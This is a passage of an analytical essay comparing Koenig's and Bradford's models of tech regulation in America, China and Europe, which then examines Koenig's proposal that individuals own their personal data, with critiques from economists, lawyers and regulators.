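Bradford, who teaches law at Columbia University, compares the same three powers by how they regulate. The American model is market-driven. It protects free speech and the incentive to innovate, and limits government intervention. The Chinese model is state-driven, and uses technology for growth while preserving social harmony and the Party's control over communication. The European model is rights-driven, based on the view that the law must step in to protect fundamental rights and democracy and to spread the benefits of technology fairly.

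Koenig arranges the three powers along a line from technology to freedom, with America in the middle. Bradford compares them by who or what they think should have the upper hand, which puts America at one end, as the power that trusts government least. Koenig attributes the American approach to a Protestant inheritance, while Bradford attributes it to decisions made since the 1990s, when Washington chose weak privacy protection and lenient antitrust enforcement, then urged other countries not to regulate or censor the internet. Bradford's explanation is easier to test and, unlike Koenig's, allows for a country to change course within a few years.

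Koenig and Bradford disagree most about Europe. Bradford sees regulation as a source of power, because companies often find it easier to apply European rules everywhere than to build separate products. Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, once hinted that the company might stay out of the EU because of its rules, but withdrew the threat within days. Still, Bradford concedes a good deal to Koenig in a 2026 article, writing that European AI start-ups raise half as much money as American ones and that Europe is unlikely to match America or China in large language models. Bradford advises Europe to concentrate on applying AI in industries where neither rival has a built-in advantage.

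Neither scheme describes pure types. Di Stefano, in *Tech Companies in the Digital Wars*, notes that all three of Bradford's models combine markets, states and rights, and differ in emphasis. Huq (2025), reviewing the debate in a Chicago law journal, questions whether the geopolitical contest is a "three empires" problem and re-examines the idea that national ideals explain what states do. That doubt applies even more strongly to Koenig, because the ideals he invokes are centuries older.

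### Europe's ban and France's cameras

The EU's AI Act of 2024, the first comprehensive and binding law on AI, bans social scoring. Article 5 forbids AI systems that rate people over a period of time by their social behaviour or personal traits, if the score leads to people being treated badly in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from, or in a way that is unjustified or out of proportion to their behaviour. The ban has applied to both companies and public authorities since February 2025. It still allows lawful assessments with a specific purpose. A bank, for example, may use AI to score borrowers on their finances, though the Act classes this as high-risk.

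Much of China's social credit system would probably fall outside this ban, since the Supreme People's Court's blacklist and Rongcheng's points scheme can both run without AI. A European copy of Sesame Credit would be more likely to violate it, for instance if it used people's shopping habits or friendships to decide who must pay a deposit on a hotel room.

Article 5 also bans manipulative AI, which comes closer to Koenig's main concern. But the ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A film recommendation or a detour on the way to work would rarely qualify, so Koenig's turnstile society remains legal in Europe.

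Koenig told Napreenko that Europe's position was already starting to weaken, citing France's cameras for the 2024 Olympics. A law of May 2023 let the authorities use software to detect certain events in video footage, such as abandoned bags, surges in a crowd or people entering a closed area. It prohibited facial recognition, so the cameras were much more limited than the ones Koenig's European acquaintances admired in Chinese schools. The trial was due to end in March 2025, months after the Games. Parliament voted to extend it until 2027, but the Constitutional Council struck the extension down because it had too little to do with the bill that contained it. The government then put the extension into its bill for the 2030 Winter Games. These repeated attempts to extend a temporary measure are good evidence for Koenig's fear of small steps, even if each step has legal limits.

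Europe also looks less hostile to technology than it did in 2019. Bradford reports that the EU is now simplifying its AI rules to ease the burden on companies and reconsidering its commitment to rights-based regulation as it tries to become more competitive.

### Washington's controls

The United States has moved the other way. An executive order of June 2026 invited developers to let the government examine their most advanced models for up to 30 days before sharing them with trusted partners. A classified test determines which models the order covers. The order expressly bars mandatory licensing, according to *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, a guide from the law firm Fenwick.

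Within weeks the government intervened in two releases. It banned foreigners from using Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5, and the public lost access to the model until 1 July. The Brennan Center (2026) called the ban chaotic. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that, under pressure from the administration, it would first release GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations.

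Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the result as, in practice, an involuntary licensing regime, and Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the framework voluntary "in name only". The administration reportedly completed the detailed framework in August but did not publish it. In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, an analysis for the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026) lists what outsiders still didn't know in October, including which models the framework covers and who may read it. Allen (2026) writes in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the campaign group Protect Democracy is suing for information about the framework.

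Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) disputes that the order was a real change, because the administration already preferred to govern through broad executive discretion. Even so, "market-driven" no longer describes how the most advanced American models reach the public. Koenig's middle position fits somewhat better, since the American government now holds back models for reasons of state while companies remain free to steer their users. The June order covers cybersecurity but not the notifications, recommendations and advertisements that worry Koenig. Koenig resented Google's secrecy, and the government is now secretive about its rules too. Stratfor warns that the controls could slow American innovation and let Chinese rivals win, much as Koenig warned that a fearful Europe would leave the field to autocrats.

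## Koenig's liberal alternative: ownership of personal data

In *Leaving the data dark ages* (The Jordan Times, 2018), Koenig argues that internet users live much like serfs in medieval France. A serf gave most of the harvest to the local lord in return for protection and the use of a mill and an oven. The serf could not build a rival mill, and the lord could take back the land when the serf died. Internet users, in Koenig's comparison, produce data that platforms profit from and receive "free" services on terms they can't negotiate. In the book, Koenig also describes Oli Frost, a young Briton who put ten years of Facebook posts up for sale on eBay in 2018. Bids reached $400 before Frost had to withdraw the offer because it broke Facebook's terms.

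Koenig wants people to gain full property rights by law over the data they produce, as French peasants gained property rights in the Revolution. Owners could use, destroy or sell their data. Léger, Landreau and colleagues (2018) developed the idea for GenerationLibre in *My data are mine*. In its introduction, Koenig considers two alternatives. The state could nationalise personal data, which Koenig rejects as digital communism, or regulators could protect data through personal rights, as the GDPR does. Koenig thinks such rights must be based on ownership.

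The comparison between users and serfs is imperfect. Facebook can copy a photograph without taking the original from the user, whereas a serf whose lord took grain had less to eat. Users can also close their accounts, while serfs couldn't leave the land. Koenig's argument about bargaining power is stronger. According to a study he cites, the average American would need 76 days to read the terms and conditions they accept in a year.

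### The data wallet

Koenig's main tool is a data wallet, a personal digital store holding a person's data and the conditions on which others may use them. The owner decides what to share, with whom, for how long and at what price, and puts these terms into a smart contract, a program that carries out an agreement automatically once its conditions are met. When the owner opens a new app, the company behind it receives the terms, and the company, not the user, has to click "I agree". Intermediaries bargain over prices on behalf of millions of people, as copyright societies do for musicians. Small payments then flow in both directions. Léger and colleagues would use a blockchain to record which rights an owner has granted, but would store the data elsewhere.

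Koenig, for example, would give his health data to researchers for free. He would withhold all location data, even if that meant paying for the navigation app Waze, and sell data about his online purchases, which would also bring him better recommendations. If Waze charged €3 a month to a user it couldn't track, and shops paid that user €1 a month for purchase records, the wallet would show a monthly balance of minus €2.

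Koenig defends the fee by arguing that someone who uses Waze without sharing a location benefits from other drivers' data and gives nothing back. Léger and colleagues imagine two drivers. Gérard visits his grandchildren on Sundays, and Camille drives a lorry all over France. Both use a traffic app for free today, although Camille's data are worth far more to it. If they owned their data, Camille could demand payment, and Gérard could pay a fee to keep his location private.

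### Where the trillion euros comes from

Koenig writes in the book that the value of Europeans' personal data approached €1 trillion in 2020, or 8 per cent of the EU's GDP, and credits the figure to the European Commission. But it comes from the Boston Consulting Group, as his introduction to the 2018 report correctly stated. The firm published it in 2012, in *The Value of Our Digital Identity*, as a forecast for 2020.

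The consultants expected organisations to gain €330 billion a year and consumers €670 billion, mainly through lower prices, saved time and free online services. Platforms therefore could not share out two thirds of the trillion, because it consists of benefits to users, including the free services that Koenig compares to the lord's mill. The consultants also expected public services and health care to receive 40 per cent of the organisations' gains, which leaves about €200 billion for all other industries. If every company gave up its entire gain, each of the EU's 500 million or so inhabitants would receive roughly €400 a year.

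Nobody knows what a single piece of data would sell for. Léger and colleagues cite a survey in which people wanted $19.60 on average for an item of personal information and $59.80 for health data. Koenig spoke of 10 to 15 cents in *Données personnelles* (2018), his debate with the radio entrepreneur Pierre Bellanger. He argued that even a tiny price matters, since a tonne of wheat has a price only because each grain has one.

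Nicolas Binctin, the law professor who wrote part of GenerationLibre's report, disagreed. Binctin set aside payments to individuals as too complex, because the value lies in the mass of data and not in any one item, and proposed instead that states charge value-added tax on the exchange of data for services. Koenig also likes this idea, but the tax would raise money for the treasury without giving users any more say than they have now.

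### Accidents and expropriation

Koenig accepts that cities would be less efficient and that there would be some additional accidents if people could withhold their data. Advertisements would be less well targeted, which few people would regret, but electricity meters would also be less smart and self-driving cars less autonomous. He even expects some relationships to break down, but thinks all this is necessary to leave individuals room to deviate.

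Koenig would allow one exception, letting the state take especially important categories of data much as it can take private land to build vital infrastructure. This would have to remain extraordinary, and a court would decide how far the public interest justified it. In the debate with Bellanger, Koenig gave tax and health databases as examples.

Koenig objected to the ladder because the person who falls never agreed to the rule. But a pedestrian hit by a car that lacked data hasn't agreed to anything either. The court would have to weigh one person's privacy against another's safety, so the exception would bring back the utilitarian reasoning that Koenig wants to keep out.

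### Smaller measures

Some of Koenig's proposals don't require a new kind of property. Users could set the criteria of recommendation systems, as they partly can at the start-up Qloo. On the music service Deezer, Koenig ignores the recommendations and picks tracks from a list based on a criterion he chooses, such as "sonatas". He also leaves YouTube when the video he chose ends, and writes friends' birthdays in a diary instead of waiting for LinkedIn to announce them. These habits let him practise free arbitration, but he calls them a laughable defence while platforms have almost unlimited access to people's data.

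Koenig finds state digital currencies terrifying, and he told Napreenko that engineers could build fully anonymous electronic payments as an alternative. A shop can't build a profile from purchases it can't link to anyone, so anonymous payments would protect people who never read a contract. They would also make tax evasion easier, a drawback he doesn't discuss there.

The proposed ban on social networks for under-16s is the least liberal item on the list, though liberals have usually accepted that children need protection from choices that adults are free to make. Australia introduced such a ban in December 2025. Enforcing a ban requires checking users' ages, and unless the checks reveal only age, adults lose some of the anonymity that Koenig wants for them.

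### Other people's data

Pierre Bellanger, the founder of the radio station Skyrock, once held views close to Koenig's but changed his mind. He told Koenig that personal data are connected like a ball of wool, although they look as separate as marbles in a bag. One person's calendar, for example, also contains other people's appointments. Suppose a shopper lets researchers compare till receipts with cases of colon cancer, and they find that a certain pattern of purchases is associated with a higher risk. An insurer could then charge more to someone who shops the same way but never took part in the study.

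Daron Acemoglu, Ali Makhdoumi, Azarakhsh Malekian and Asuman Ozdaglar modeled this problem in "Too Much Data" (2022). In their model, a platform offers users money for their data, and each user accepts if the offer covers their loss of privacy. That loss shrinks as the platform learns more about them from other people's data.

Two hypothetical users, Ana and Ben, are so alike that either one's data reveal 81 per cent of what the platform wants to know about the other. Each values complete privacy at €10, and a complete profile of either is worth €20 to the platform. If Ana were the only seller, she would ask for €10. But if Ben sells too, only 19 per cent of her privacy is left to protect, so she will accept €1.90. The same goes for Ben. The platform pays €3.80 in total for profiles worth €40, and the two users lose privacy they value at €20.

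Now suppose Ana values her privacy at €100. The platform finds her data too expensive and buys only Ben's, for €10. Although Ana owns her data and has not sold it, the platform still learns 81 per cent of what it wanted to know about her, so she loses €81 worth of privacy and receives nothing.

Koenig hopes that data ownership will weaken monopolies by giving people the power to withdraw. Acemoglu and the other economists found that competition between platforms doesn't necessarily solve the problem and may make it worse. In "A Relational Theory of Data Governance" (2021), the legal scholar Salomé Viljoen argues that companies value data largely for what it reveals about groups of similar people. A contract between one user and one platform therefore leaves out most of the people it affects. Viljoen would have democratic institutions decide which uses of data to allow.

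Koenig replied to Bellanger that technology will eventually divide shared data among their owners. Facial recognition, for example, could let everyone in a group photograph choose whether to be recognisable and perhaps earn money from it. But the software would have to recognise everyone before it could apply their choices. Dividing the data also wouldn't help the stranger with the insurance bill, because nobody owns a statistical pattern.

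Cooperatives are a better answer. Koenig belongs to one, myCo, whose members pool their data, share the dividends equally and have one vote each. If Ana and Ben from the first example bargained together, they could refuse €3.80 and hold out for at least €20. But a cooperative would need to include most of the people who resemble its members, or the platform could buy data from those outside it.

### Privacy for sale

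If privacy has a price, people with little money will be the first to sell it. Koenig accepts that privacy would become negotiable and responds by proposing a universal income, another GenerationLibre policy. A person with a secure income can more easily turn down a bad offer, but a fee of €10 a month is still a greater burden for a cleaner than for a surgeon. Koenig also points to experiments in India in which poor people spent cash grants sensibly, paying off debts or sending children to school. These experiments are good evidence against the idea that the poor waste money, but weaker evidence that they would make good decisions about selling their data, because people can see what a new roof costs but not what a company will infer from their location in five years.

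Julien Aubert, a member of parliament in the audience at the debate, gave the example of a lorry driver who might sell driving data and learn years later that it had helped to build the AI that replaced lorry drivers. Each driver would have little reason to refuse, since one driver's data would make almost no difference.

French and European authorities object on principle. The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, rejected data ownership in a 2014 report because it would abandon an approach based on protecting the individual. The president of the CNIL, the French data protection authority, told Koenig that people would end up selling their kidneys. In 2017, the European Data Protection Supervisor, who advises EU institutions on privacy, also compared the market for personal data to the market for human organs, arguing that the existence of a market does not justify giving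 it legal approval.

Koenig replies that companies already make money from personal data, so refusing a share to the people who produce it protects nobody's dignity. This exposes an inconsistency in the authorities' position, but they could also resolve it by restricting the companies' trade in data. Koenig thinks a ban on that trade would destroy the digital economy, which goes too far, since websites can also sell advertisements matched to the page rather than the reader.

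### A tenant's lock

Koenig cares more about people's power to refuse to share their data than about payment for it. Just as a landowner may grow nothing but thistles and brambles, a data owner could keep everything private. Koenig compares the GDPR to a door on a house, to which ownership would add a lock.

Aubert also answered this objection, pointing out that a landlord can't walk into a tenant's home even if the tenant hasn't paid the rent. Tenants can lock doors they don't own because the law protects their private life separately from property.

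Koenig agreed that privacy and property are different and accepted that nobody could sell certain rights, such as the right to have data deleted or moved to another service. Following John Stuart Mill, who held that people can't sell themselves into slavery, he concluded that nobody can sell the power to consent. An owner would sell something like a copyright licence. Bellanger noted that the GDPR ties consent to specific purposes, so a buyer would need fresh permission for every new use.

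This is very different from selling a field, and the control Koenig wants doesn't seem to require ownership. GenerationLibre developed a contract model alongside a property model in *Aux data, citoyens !* (2019). Start-ups already use the GDPR's right to data portability to build data wallets. *Fuite de données* (2026), GenerationLibre's statement on data leaks, refers to the 2018 report but relies on civil liability and insurance to make companies invest in security.

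Ownership would still make consent the usual requirement for using personal data. The GDPR lets companies use some of it without consent if they have a "legitimate interest" that outweighs the person's interests and rights. Lawmakers could also require consent by default without creating property rights, but the language of ownership makes the demand for consent easy to understand.

Either kind of right is hard to enforce. Pistor (2020), in *Preventing Data Authoritarianism*, points out that consumers can't stop Apple from breaking its privacy promises or even find out whether it has. Léger and colleagues concede that once a buyer has the data, no technical barrier stops the buyer from copying it, and that a single sale could in theory destroy the owner's market.

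### Consent or pay

In GenerationLibre's *Mes data sont à moi* (2018), Koenig described a basic choice for users, who could either keep their data and pay for the platform or sell their data to Facebook at the market price. Facebook's parent company, Meta, introduced a paid option in Europe in November 2023. Users could pay from €9.99 a month for a version without advertisements or use the free version with personalised advertising. Meta set the price, and users received no money for their data.

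The EU's Court of Justice seemed to leave room for such a model in July 2023, when it ruled that users who refuse unnecessary data processing must have an equivalent alternative, "if necessary for an appropriate fee". But in April 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, concluded that large platforms could not in most cases obtain valid consent by offering users only a choice between consenting and paying. It urged them to consider a free version with less tracking. A year later the European Commission fined Meta €200 million under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms. In December 2025 the Commission announced that Meta would let users choose between fully personalised advertisements and less personalised ones based on less data.

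European regulators have therefore moved away from Koenig's market. Koenig might call a user of the free, less tracked version a fare-dodger, but that user still brings in revenue by seeing advertisements. Meta's scheme isn't a full test of data ownership, because it had no intermediaries to bargain for users, but it does show what happens when the stronger party sets the terms of both options.

### The browser signal

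A second European idea came closer to the data wallet. The Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws that the Commission proposed on 19 November 2025, included an Article 88b on machine-readable consent signals. People would state their preferences once, for instance in their browser, and websites would have to respect them. Koenig's wallet also starts with people stating their preferences, but it adds prices, a blockchain and a property right.

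BEUC (2026), the European consumer federation, welcomed the signals as one of the few parts of the package that would make life simpler for consumers. Broadcasters and publishers opposed the new consent rules in May 2026, according to Agence Europe's *European media associations call for changes to consent model in Digital Omnibus*. PPC Land's *EU Council drops cookie signal after Google lobbying* reports that on 18 June the Council, which represents the member states, dropped the article from its draft after intense lobbying in which Google played a central role. Rijo (2026) reports in *19 groups ask EU to re-insert the cookie banner fix Google lobbied* that 19 groups asked lawmakers in September to restore the article and make the signals binding for each company and each purpose.

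The member states agreed their position on 21 October without any such duty for browsers. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, explains that they want fewer cookie banners and an explicit rule letting companies train and run AI on personal data under "legitimate interest", without asking for consent. Many developers already rely on that argument, but its legality was disputed. None of this is law yet. The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027. Its camps were still far apart in October, according to Ströbele Romero (2026) in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*.

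The dispute supports Koenig's complaint that the GDPR lets companies write the terms. It also suggests that the main obstacle to data ownership is political. Lawmakers could not agree on a free signal that doesn't pay users, and data ownership would threaten the same companies' revenue much more.

### Ownership against the state

Koenig worries about governments as well as platforms, since engineers in China routinely hand data to the police. He believes ownership of personal data would restrain both. The Conseil d'État had warned that it would create serious legal problems for public authorities, which Koenig saw as an argument in its favour. In the introduction to GenerationLibre's report, he hopes that the state would have to explain, before a judge if necessary, how its agencies, including the intelligence services, collect data.

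Owning personal data could make a difference in France, because the government usually obeys its courts. A tax office that wanted everyone's bank records would have to prove a public need, and citizens could appeal. But judges can require the government to justify such access even without data ownership. American courts, for example, have protected emails from warrantless searches because people reasonably expect them to be private.

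Where the courts answer to the ruling party, an expropriation hearing would give data owners very little protection. The Chinese police could demand Alibaba's records in the name of public security, and an owner would have no independent judge to turn to. Data ownership would also change little about the Supreme People's Court's blacklist, because its names come from the court's own judgments and debtors couldn't withhold them. In December 2022, China's leadership itself called for a system of data property rights, with separate rights to hold data, process it and sell the resulting products. The proposal was meant to help companies trade data and did not reduce the Party's own access.

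A market in personal data also lets governments buy information that they would otherwise need a court's permission to collect. In 2023, US intelligence officials declassified a report showing that American agencies buy commercially available data about people, including some information of this kind. An owner could use a data wallet to forbid sale to the police, but would have to trust every later buyer to respect that condition. A ban on collecting the data protects people from the state better than a right to sell it.
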